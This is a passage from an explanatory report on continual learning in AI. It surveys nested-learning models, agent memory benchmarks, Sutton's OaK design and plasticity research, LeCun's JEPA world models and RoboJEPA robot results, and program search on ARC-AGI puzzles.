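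*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea further. The team observes that a transformer's parts work at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism responds to every new token, while the layers that hold its long-term knowledge never change after training. Brains work at many speeds in between, and the team built a model called HOPE to do the same. HOPE starts with a version of Titans that also learns how to adjust itself, followed by a chain of blocks that update at different rates. In an invented example, the first block updates every 10 tokens, the next every 1,000 and the last every 100,000. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget. Slower blocks change less and keep knowledge for longer, so they may still hold what a fast block has lost, which lets the model partly recover it.

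Developers could convert the fixed layers of an existing transformer into blocks of this kind instead of training a new model from random weights. In one experiment, HOPE had to learn new categories of text in stages without losing the earlier ones. On all three text datasets, it was more accurate than the other continual learning methods tested and than a model that simply kept the examples in its context. The comparison with that model is direct, small-scale evidence that changing weights can work better than keeping examples in context.

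Bing Liu, the textbook author who thinks no system yet learns as people do, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that its inventors were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He also thinks that HOPE still depends on people to prepare its training data, and that a model with several learning systems running at once is hard to control because nobody can tell which one made a mistake. The paper isn't only about forgetting, since it also tests HOPE on learning new languages, but nobody has shown HOPE picking up a skill from messy, everyday work. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, how far the results went towards continual learning, he said they might be enough, "but I doubt that".

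The other objection is that HOPE is small. The roboticist Chris Paxton noted that it had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, while outsiders estimate that Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion. He thought HOPE was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". A method that works at this size may well work at a larger one, as the transformer did, but many methods stop working as models grow.

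### Whether forgetting was the wrong problem

Lampinen thinks the field focused on forgetting for too long. For decades, researchers trained small networks, which forget a lot, on long sequences of tasks. Large models forget less, and pre-training helps larger models more.

The dish network suggests one reason. If it has a third weight, for "soup", and is trained on the noodles and then the soup as before, the correction for the soup is split between "spicy" and "soup". The network gets the soup right after one step, and its prediction for the noodles falls from 1 to 0.25, compared with −0.5 in the smaller network. A larger network can spread the correction for a new task over more weights, so the weights an old task depends on change less.

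His best evidence is that companies already train language models in successive stages with very different data, from pre-training to practice on worked examples to reinforcement learning. If each stage destroyed what the model had learned in the one before, the finished model wouldn't work. Researchers did measure some loss, but the knowledge was often still inside the network, and retraining only the last layers brought it back.

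This is a strong argument, but it doesn't resolve the problem. Developers choose the data for each stage carefully, and they can check the result and start again if something breaks. A model that learned from one employee's working day would get a narrow, repetitive stream of data that nobody was checking. Lin and colleagues' results show the damage such a stream can do, at least to a small model. Transformer also reported some evidence that larger language models forget more, which contradicts Lampinen's account.

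Networks can also become worse at learning new tasks after learning many others, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Lampinen says common training techniques such as weight decay already reduce it considerably, and a newer method, continual backpropagation, addresses it directly.

He thinks the main thing missing is cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they learn entirely new domains less efficiently than that training would suggest, which was the pessimists' original complaint.

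Lampinen considers context distillation one promising method. First, the model answers questions with useful material in its context, such as notes on how a company writes its reports. Then it trains to give the same answers without the notes, which moves the skill from the context into the weights. He thinks this might be enough when combined with note-taking and retrieval, because the obstacles may be mainly practical. Frequently updating a large model is expensive, and keeping different weights for each user is more expensive still. Alternatively, AI systems may need to lose the sharp boundary between context and weights. Human memory has no such boundary and works over every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

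### How much agents gain from experience

Several benchmarks in 2026 tried to measure whether agents improve with practice. The difficulty is that a capable agent can do well without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues deal with this in Continual Learning Bench by running each system twice on the same sequence of problems. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh every time. The score is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

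normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without)

If a system scores 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.6, or 25%.

The six sequences contain 301 problems. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Its tables have cryptic names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more by using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other sequences involve fixing software, monitoring radio signals, estimating patients' survival, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with a fixed weakness.

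The best gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. Three of the models also ran with a notepad that they updated themselves:

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Notes did worse for two of the three models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also lost points on ARC-AGI-3 when they had to rely on notes. When conditions changed, notes were better at preserving Sonnet's old lessons, while the full history helped it more with adapting. ACE, a specialised memory system, gained only 8.6%, although it was the most expensive of all the systems at $62.80 a run.

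Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory is a little too strong. Another memory system, Mem0, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, matching the model's gain with its full history, and both figures have wide margins of error. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 gains 22.4% and full history 18.9%, while GPT-5.4 gains 15.6% with its own notes, twice the figure in the paper. The order in the middle of the table is therefore unreliable.

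In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with a top gain of 24.1%. It had no results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable or any other model from the second half of the year. It also had no human scores, although Snorkel AI was working on adding them. Without them, nobody can say whether a 25% gain is far below what a person would achieve.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' memory on sequences of coding, online research and language reasoning tasks. Some sequences were designed so that the solution to an early task would be useful in a later one, while in ordinary sequences it might not be. On the designed sequences, memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up reusable knowledge. On ordinary sequences and separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. This result is discouraging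 for notes, because employers don't usually arrange tasks so that each prepares for the next.

The Continual Learning Exam, from October, is the nearest thing to a test on late-2026 models. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same job, and an agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. All 17 set-ups used models with fixed weights and stored what they learned in the harness. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments. Unlike the results of Continual Learning Bench, these completion rates depend on general ability as well as learning, since an agent may fail because the work is hard. Detailed feedback and a second attempt raised the rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

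Epoch AI got a clearer result from the card game Earthborne Rangers. People take two to four hours to play through the part used in its benchmark once, and mastering the game can take dozens of hours, so this is closer to learning a trade than ARC-AGI-3 is. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played up to 30 times. Epoch gave them the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes. Their scores barely improved and stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. This directly supports the narrower form of the pessimists' second premise, at least for models from the first half of 2026.

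Newer models may use their notes better. According to the newsletter Natural20 and monkfrom.earth's blog post *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic reported that a persistent set of files improved Claude Fable 5's play in another card game, Slay the Spire, three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This is the company's own example from one game, and if Opus 4.8 gained very little, Fable 5's gain could also be small.

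The evidence against notes does not yet show that weight updates work better. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor the Continual Learning Exam tested a method that changes weights. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* covers both kinds of method. Its benchmark, ImprintBench, uses news events, software changes and users' changing preferences to check whether a system can drop outdated beliefs and combine new facts with old ones. Methods based on retrieval and methods based on training both failed systematically.

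### The predictions for 2026

Dario Amodei said that continual learning might prove easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away.

With less than a month of the year left, the published evidence doesn't support Douglas's prediction. The Continual Learning Exam describes Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, two leading products for office work and programming, as systems that learn through stored memories and reusable instructions. The workflows for saving and using these are largely fixed in advance, though the agents have some choice about what to keep. Someone who counts this as continual learning can say that it improved during 2026, but it is hard to call a system that passes fewer than half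 of its assignments a satisfying solution. Amodei's claim is too vague to score, because it fits both a future in which longer contexts and better notes are enough and one in which weights change.

Companies may keep a product's weights fixed even if they know how to update them. They may want to protect the model from malicious users, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid once a model had changed. A company could also use an updating method internally for months before anyone outside heard of it. Published work is a better guide than products to what researchers can do. Its successes are still mostly with learning facts and categories, in models less than a thousandth of the size Patel estimates for frontier models.

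## Agents that learn from their own experience

Better notes, longer contexts and weight updates would all extend a language model. Two well-known critics think the language model is the wrong starting point, or at best one part of the answer, because it learns mainly from text that people wrote. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, started Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed to build an agent that learns continually by acting. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which is developing world models of physical environments that machines could use to plan their actions. AMI had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

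### Why learning would never be finished

Sutton dislikes the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. Oak Lab's founding idea is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation and has to keep changing as the agent meets new parts of the world. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton told an audience at MIT in May that a truly intelligent agent has to learn while in use, according to the university's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

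Suppose a delivery robot can store only one number, its estimate of how long a delivery takes. It alternates between a district where a delivery takes 10 minutes and one where it takes 30, spending 100 days in each before switching. If the estimate has to stay fixed, the average error can't be lower than 10 minutes. If the robot instead moves its estimate halfway to the true time every day, it is wrong by 20 minutes when it enters a new district, then by 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. These errors add up to about 40 minutes over the 100 days, or an average of 0.4 minutes a day.

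A robot that could store two numbers and recognise the districts wouldn't need to keep relearning. The argument therefore holds only if the world stays bigger than the agent, however large agents become. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* tries to guarantee this by modelling the agent as part of the environment, which constrains the agent whatever its capacity.

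This is a good argument that an agent must keep adapting, but it doesn't show that the weights must change. A language model with fixed weights could track the delivery times in its context, much as a trained network can estimate a new coin's bias from its flips. Sutton's case is stronger for skills that take months to learn and are hard to write down.

### How an OaK agent would work

Sutton's proposed design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists three special features. Every component learns continually, each weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in five steps. Here is how those steps might go for a robot in an office building:

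1. **Feature construction.** From its sensor readings, the robot forms a new signal, such as "an open lift is in front of me".
2. **Subtask.** It sets itself the goal of making that signal come on.
3. **Option.** By trial and error, it learns a way of behaving that achieves the goal, and when to stop. Researchers call this an option.
4. **Model.** It learns to predict where the option will leave it and how much reward it will collect on the way.
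5. **Planning.** It combines these predictions into a plan, such as going to the lift, riding to the third floor and finding the printer. That takes three steps of reasoning instead of thousands of motor commands.

New features can build on old ones, so the robot could form more and more abstract ideas. If this worked, a robot that moved to another building could learn faster by recombining options it already had.

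The learned step sizes are meant to separate useful signals from noise. Suppose a café predicts its sales from the temperature and a random number. Errors keep pushing the temperature's weight in the same direction until it is about right, so the algorithm increases that weight's step size. They push the random number's weight up one day and down the next, so the algorithm reduces its step size. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* that common training algorithms such as Adam instead set step sizes by a rule of thumb.

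Oak Lab's first research post tested NetworkIDBD, a version of the IDBD algorithm for neural networks. NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in noisy data, while standard training fit the noise, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. Oak Lab's methods learn from each moment of experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it. The company aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

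OaK is still largely a plan. Sutton says that some parts would be finished if continual deep learning worked reliably, and that for others there are many ideas but no specific proposal. OaK is not yet a credible path, because a credible path needs a solution that can be described for every missing step.

### Keeping a network able to learn

The programme's best published evidence concerns loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a Nature paper that Sutton co-wrote, demonstrated this decline in several experiments.

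In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, repeating this for thousands of pairs. For each pair, it went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was tested on 200 images. It got up to 88% of the test images right on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it did little better than a simple linear network, and at some step sizes it did worse.

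In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of picture, starting with five and adding five at a time. At each stage, the team compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The original network did better at first, but after 40 kinds it began to lose its ability to learn, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

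The most severe failure came from a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the team changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the robot adapted worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every time, and most of the network's units had become dormant.

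Continual backpropagation, the team's remedy, adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit matters to the units it feeds:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights)

A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and −0.02 contributes 2 × 0.03, or 0.06. A unit with an output of only 0.5 but outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The algorithm would reset the first unit before the second because it contributes less, even though it is more active.

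To reset a unit, the algorithm gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros stop the new unit from disturbing what the network already does, but they also give it the lowest possible score. The algorithm therefore protects the unit from another reset for a set number of updates, for example 1,000, to give it time to become useful. Resets are rare. In the 100-picture experiment, the algorithm replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

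This removed the loss of plasticity in the 100-picture experiment and gave the best results on the picture pairs. Combined with slight weight decay, it let the robot keep improving through all 50 million steps on the constant floor.

The results show that standard training can't continue forever, but they give little evidence about whether language models are near the point where this matters. The team notes that a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive, and that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. Weight decay alone kept the network improving for at least 5,000 picture pairs. In another test, with scrambled images of digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some.

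These experiments don't establish Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. In the 100-picture experiment, the team kept training on the old pictures so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result. The experiments also don't show fast learning. The network goes through 1,200 pictures 250 times to learn to tell cats from houses, which is slow even if it can keep learning at that rate indefinitely.

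Sutton also has an argument against language models that doesn't depend on OaK. In June, he said that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. The mathematical proofs of 2026 contradict his conclusion. But software can check a formal proof, so Sutton may still be right about work that software can't check.

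### Predicting abstractions instead of pixels

LeCun objects to what present methods try to predict. In a video of a street, nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, but it is easy to predict that the tree will stay where it is and that a passing car will keep going. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves. In a March statement reposted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), AMI called generative models "astonishingly successful" for language but said they don't work well on unpredictable sensor data.

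LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its two main parts are an encoder, which turns each image into a long list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor, which estimates the next representation from the current one. Training reduces the difference between the predicted representation and the one the encoder produces from the real next image. The representation can omit details such as leaves.

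This freedom can cause a problem called collapse, where the encoder produces the same numbers for every image, making the predictions perfect but useless. One solution is to train the encoder first and then freeze it. Another is to penalise representations that aren't varied enough.

*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains that irrelevant detail is a much smaller problem in text, because language is already a compressed description of the world. LeCun can therefore admit that language models are good at language and still call them a dead end, as he did at a conference in July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

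Recent generative models make it hard to argue that pixel prediction works badly. In September, the company World Labs released a world model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video, and World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model improves as training compute grows. LeCun still called predicting pixels a false problem that month, according to the headline of Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. The better argument for JEPA now is that it needs less computation. A planner may have to simulate thousands of possible futures before each movement, and it doesn't need a fully rendered image of any of them.

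### One planning step

The largest published test of this idea is a family of models from Meta, LeCun's former employer. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, give the robot a single picture of the finished task, such as a block in a bowl, and have it search for actions that lead there:

best actions = the sequence that minimises |predicted final representation − goal representation|

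One step of planning works like this:

1. The encoder turns the current camera images and the goal picture into representations.
2. The planner samples many short sequences of actions at random.
3. For each sequence, the predictor estimates the representation after the first action, then uses that estimate to predict the result of the second, and so on to the end.
4. The planner measures how far each predicted ending is from the goal.
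5. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones similar to them and repeats the comparison. This is called the cross-entropy method.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes new pictures and starts again.

In a simplified example, a representation holds only two numbers, both in centimetres: the gap between the gripper and a cup, and the cup's height. The goal picture shows the cup in the gripper at a height of 20 cm, so the picture's representation is (0, 20).

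| Sequence | Predicted ending | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, reach, grip | (10, 0) | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Reach, lift, grip | (15, 0) | 15 + 20 = 35 |
| Reach, grip, lift | (0, 18) | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The planner would then try variations of the third sequence. A real representation contains about half a million numbers for each low-resolution camera view, and none of them has such a simple meaning. The largest model has 8 billion weights, and planning with it takes several seconds even on several processors.

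Errors build up when the predictor works from its own estimates. The team first trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from those estimates. Larger models then had no consistent advantage on a simulated task where the arm had to go around an obstacle, and one with 300 million weights beat one with a billion. Training on ten steps fixed this. As training compute grew, abilities appeared in a fairly clear order: simple arm movements, moving while holding an object, avoiding an obstacle and finally pushing an object to a target.

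### Results on robots

The models trained on 15,022 hours of video, of which 6,692 hours were distinct robot activity with recorded actions, from 12 kinds of robot. They then controlled a real robot arm without any training specific to the test tasks. The team also ran two vision-language-action models, which take written instructions and output movements:

| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
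|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA did much better at grasping and lifting, but π0.5 succeeded about twice as often at the hardest task. The team warns against treating this as a direct comparison. RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal while the other two models received text, and developers had fine-tuned those two on data from this type of robot. The team suspects that π0.5 failed at lifting because its training data rarely included instructions with the word "lift".

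At 16 waking hours a day, 6,692 hours is about 14 months of experience, less than a toddler has had. But RoboJEPA's encoder was trained on far more. It is a version of V-JEPA 2.1, whose predecessor learned from over a million hours of internet video, or about 170 years at the same rate. A person with a few hours' practice on an unfamiliar arm would be unlikely to fail 73% of the time when trying to move an object.

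More encouragingly for fast learning, RoboJEPA can attempt a new task from a picture of the goal, without further practice. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, recommend world models partly for this reason. So far this works only for simple tasks, and not reliably. The models are also close to the limit of what they can learn from their training data, so the team expects that further progress will require more varied robot experience as well as larger models.

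Better planning improved performance with a much smaller model. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 17 million weights to suggest promising actions as well as predict their results. The planner improves these suggestions instead of starting from random ones. Across ten simulated tasks, it succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for an earlier JEPA, LeWorldModel. When the goal was 100 steps away, its success rate on four of the tasks fell to 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. LeWAM also planned 32 times faster. In the paper's tests on physical robots, the model copied demonstrations rather than planning towards a goal picture.

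Every planner described here needs someone to supply the goal. A photograph can show a block in a bowl, but it can't show a satisfied client or a sound legal argument. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), a paper on a model also called LeWAM, lists the need for a supplied goal as a weakness, along with slow planning and the lack of tests on real-world data.

Longer tasks probably require planning at several levels, as OaK does with its options. LeCun proposed a hierarchical JEPA for this purpose that would predict at several timescales, according to *VJEPA* (2026). *VJEPA* also notes that existing JEPA world models make a single prediction and can't represent uncertainty about the outcome. If a cup might tip left or right, a planner needs to account for both.

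AMI has released little that outsiders can check. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from September, uses AMI as the main example of secrecy in the field. French Tech Journal, which tracks the company, attributes a hierarchical JEPA to it, but also describes AMI in one place as a Zurich start-up with $30 million, so the attribution is weak evidence. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's aim in theory but showed that current models were brittle.

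### Games, reward and exploration

Games provided the first strong evidence that world models can make learning more efficient. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero learned 26 Atari games separately, starting from random weights and playing each for about two hours. It learned to predict the rewards its actions would bring and used those predictions to search ahead. Its median score was slightly above that of human testers, who had practised for about as long, so it matched people's sample efficiency in these games with almost no prior knowledge.

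The Dreamer programs instead train agents inside their world models, so an agent can try thousands of imagined actions for each real one. Zholus and colleagues credit the third version, from 2023, with succeeding across a wide range of tasks without changes to its settings. A related project, DayDreamer, taught physical robots to walk and handle objects. Later researchers trained much larger world models on video, including driving footage and scenes that a user can explore.

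These methods didn't lead straight to general AI, partly because they relied on the scores that games provide. The 26 Atari games also left out some of the hardest to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must take many correct actions before earning any points. An agent that tries actions at random almost never scores any, so it has little to learn from.

One remedy is to reward the agent for finding something new. But an agent that seeks surprises may spend all its time watching television static, which is always unpredictable. JEPA could help by leaving such noise out of its representation. OaK would have the agent set its own subtasks, but the agent would still have to work out which ones are worth learning, and somebody would still have to define the overall reward. Even the tools for measuring progress on this problem are new. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026)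 provides a simple test world for studying never-ending exploration.

The company Induction Labs reported progress in November on letting a model choose what to explore. Its model explored a computer terminal, where users type commands and read the results. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the method produced up to five times more diverse states, and the company used this experience to train a world model of the terminal. The resulting model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark it hadn't trained on.

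This is good evidence that self-chosen experience can be useful training data. However, a terminal is an unusually easy place to explore, because it responds instantly, costs little to use and can be reset after a mistake. Only this stage of training used no human supervision. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model.

### Whether language models already do this

Language models build world models too, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games without a separate predictor. A supporter of LeCun can answer that those games contain far less irrelevant detail than a camera image. That reply is reasonable for robots but weaker as an argument about AGI, because a lot of cognitive work consists of text, numbers and software, which language models already handle well.

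Neither Sutton's nor LeCun's programme has produced anything that matches language models on general tasks. Their supporters can say that the comparison is premature, because Oak Lab is only a few months old and RoboJEPA's largest predictor is, by Patel's estimate, hundreds of times smaller than a frontier language model. But language models also had to improve steadily at small sizes before companies paid for large ones. RoboJEPA has begun to show such gains for robots, while OaK as a whole has no such results yet.

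The approaches may also be complementary. Sutton himself says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. A language model could turn the instruction "clear the table" into a picture of a clear table, and a JEPA planner could work out the movements to get there. If a combination like this succeeded, LeCun would be right that language models aren't enough, but they would still be part of the path to general AI.

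## Program search and designs taken from human cognition

One explanation for how fast people learn is that they build small, reusable models of how things work, starting from strong assumptions about objects, causes and other people's aims. A child who has seen a ball knock over a cup, for example, expects a thrown shoe to knock over a vase. Brenden Lake and colleagues made this case in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They conjectured that a competent player of the video game Frostbite could switch to a new goal, such as scoring as few points as possible, with little or no extra practice. The player could use the same model of the game to make a different plan, while a system that had only learned which button to press in each situation would have to start again.

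Program search looks for a computer program that explains a handful of examples. Programs make good models for this purpose because a few lines of code can cover cases that nobody has seen before.

### One small puzzle

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle on a grid of two by two squares:

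| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Top left square red | Top right square blue |
| Example 2 | Both top squares red | Both top squares blue |
| Test | Both left squares red | ? |

Suppose there are four instructions: mirror the grid left to right, mirror it top to bottom, rotate it a quarter-turn clockwise, and turn red to blue. The search goes like this:

1. It tries the four programs with one instruction. All of them fail example 1, because none both moves the square and changes its colour.
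2. It tries the 16 programs with two instructions. Four pass example 1. They combine the colour change, in either order, with the left-right mirror or the rotation.
3. It runs those four on example 2. Rotation moves the top row to the right-hand side, so only the two programs with the mirror survive, and they always give the same result.
4. It runs either one on the test grid and gets two blue squares on the right.

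A longer program, such as "If exactly one square is coloured, mirror the grid; then turn red to blue", also fits both examples but leaves the test squares on the left. The search favours the shorter program because nothing in the examples requires the extra condition. With enough extra conditions, a program can fit any set of examples, so a good fit is weaker evidence for a long program than for a short one.

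Program search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. A language with b instructions has b^L programs of length L. If a language has 100 instructions and a puzzle needs a program eight instructions long, there are 100^8, or 10^16, candidates. A computer that tests a million a second would need more than 300 years to test them all.

A neural network can use the examples to predict which instructions are likely. If it narrows each of the eight steps to three instructions, only 3^8 = 6,561 programs remain, and searching them takes less than a hundredth of a second. But the right instruction has to be on the shortlist at every step. If each shortlist has a 90% chance of including it, all eight do only 43% of the time.

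Another remedy is to save useful combinations of instructions as new instructions. A search that often mirrors a grid and then recolours it can store the pair as a single step. When stored pairs shorten an eight-step program to four steps, the search covers about 100 million candidates and takes less than two minutes. A program called DreamCoder builds a library this way, so it gets faster with experience.

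### A game learner that started with human concepts

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested what strong assumptions can do for learning speed. Their agent, EMPA, expects a game to contain classes of objects, some of which move by themselves or pursue goals. It expects contact between objects to have effects, such as pushing, destroying or picking up, and it expects some condition for winning. It writes each theory of a game as a short program and scores it with Bayes' rule:

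probability of the rules, given the play so far ∝ probability of that play under the rules × prior probability of the rules

With only ten classes of object, EMPA's language can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 games. EMPA doesn't have to test them one by one, because the first factor splits into separate parts for how objects behave, what happens when they touch and how the game ends. If each part had 1,000 possible versions, scoring the parts separately would mean comparing 3,000 versions instead of a billion combinations.

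EMPA explores by planning ways to bring together kinds of objects it hasn't yet seen touch. Once it has a likely theory, it uses the theory to simulate future moves and breaks distant goals into nearer ones.

The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games, using this measure:

learning efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

A player who clears all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 0.005, about 1,600 times the score of a player who clears only two levels in 250,000 steps. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and beat people on roughly two-thirds of them. A standard deep RL program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. When the team replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random actions,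 the program failed badly in games that require a long chain of steps, such as finding a key before opening a door.

So the right assumptions are enough for human-like speed in these games. But the team made the task much easier than it is for a person looking at a screen. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Its theories used part of the language in which the games' designers had written the rules, and nobody has a ready-made language of this sort for office work. In Chollet's terms, the priors contained a large share of each solution.

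### Language models as programmers

A language model can guide a search and write the programs in an ordinary language such as Python. It was trained on a huge amount of code, so its first attempt is often close, and it can run the program, look at the errors and try again. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this cycle the refinement loop and names it the defining theme of that year.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists several examples of program search. One system inspired by DreamCoder scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $2.56 a puzzle, and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Jeremy Berman, an ARC competitor, first had models evolve Python functions, then switched to instructions in plain English and reached 79.6% and 29.4% on the two tests, so the "program" evidently doesn't have to be code. The Decoder reported that the company Poetiq later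 reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2, where the average human test-taker scores 60%, by having GPT-5.2 write, run and repair a program for each puzzle. Poetiq ran that test itself, before any official one.

In July 2026, the Schema harness applied the same idea to ARC-AGI-3. Models write each game's rules as code and test the code against what has happened so far. The harness's success on the public games doesn't show how much the code contributed, since the models were also very capable.

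Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated the two. Four versions of one agent played each public game once per setting. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated it. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program, for instance by replacing special cases with shared rules. The fourth also had tools that replayed every recorded move in the simulation and reported any cell that differed from the real screen. All four could write small scripts at any time.

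| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The full procedure always scored highest, but at extra high effort its lead over the text-only version shrank from 13 points with GPT-5.4 to 2 with GPT-5.5. The full procedure also used far more computation. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the text-only score by 25 to 32 points, depending on the effort level. Requiring GPT-5.5 to write a program, but not to check it, made its results slightly worse, perhaps because an agent that plans with a faulty simulation can be confidently wrong.

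With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only agent finished every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The checked program still scored higher, and it also finished every level at a lower effort setting. Sol was released after the public games, so its training data may have included material about them. Rodionov therefore takes these results to show only that the public set has become too easy.

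Other teams have also found that they can remove most of the machinery. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes how one agent with 50 lines of instructions replaced a team of six specialised agents, which had 1,821 lines of prompts and a 4,690-line checking engine. The simpler system still builds a world model and tests its predictions. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1%. NVIDIA designed a different system, AVO, to interact directly with the games instead of building an explicit program of the rules. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports that AVO scored 100% with Claude Opus 5, and that its own harness solved every level with the same model and only basic tools for searching and editing files.

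### The ARC-AGI-2 prize and networks trained from scratch

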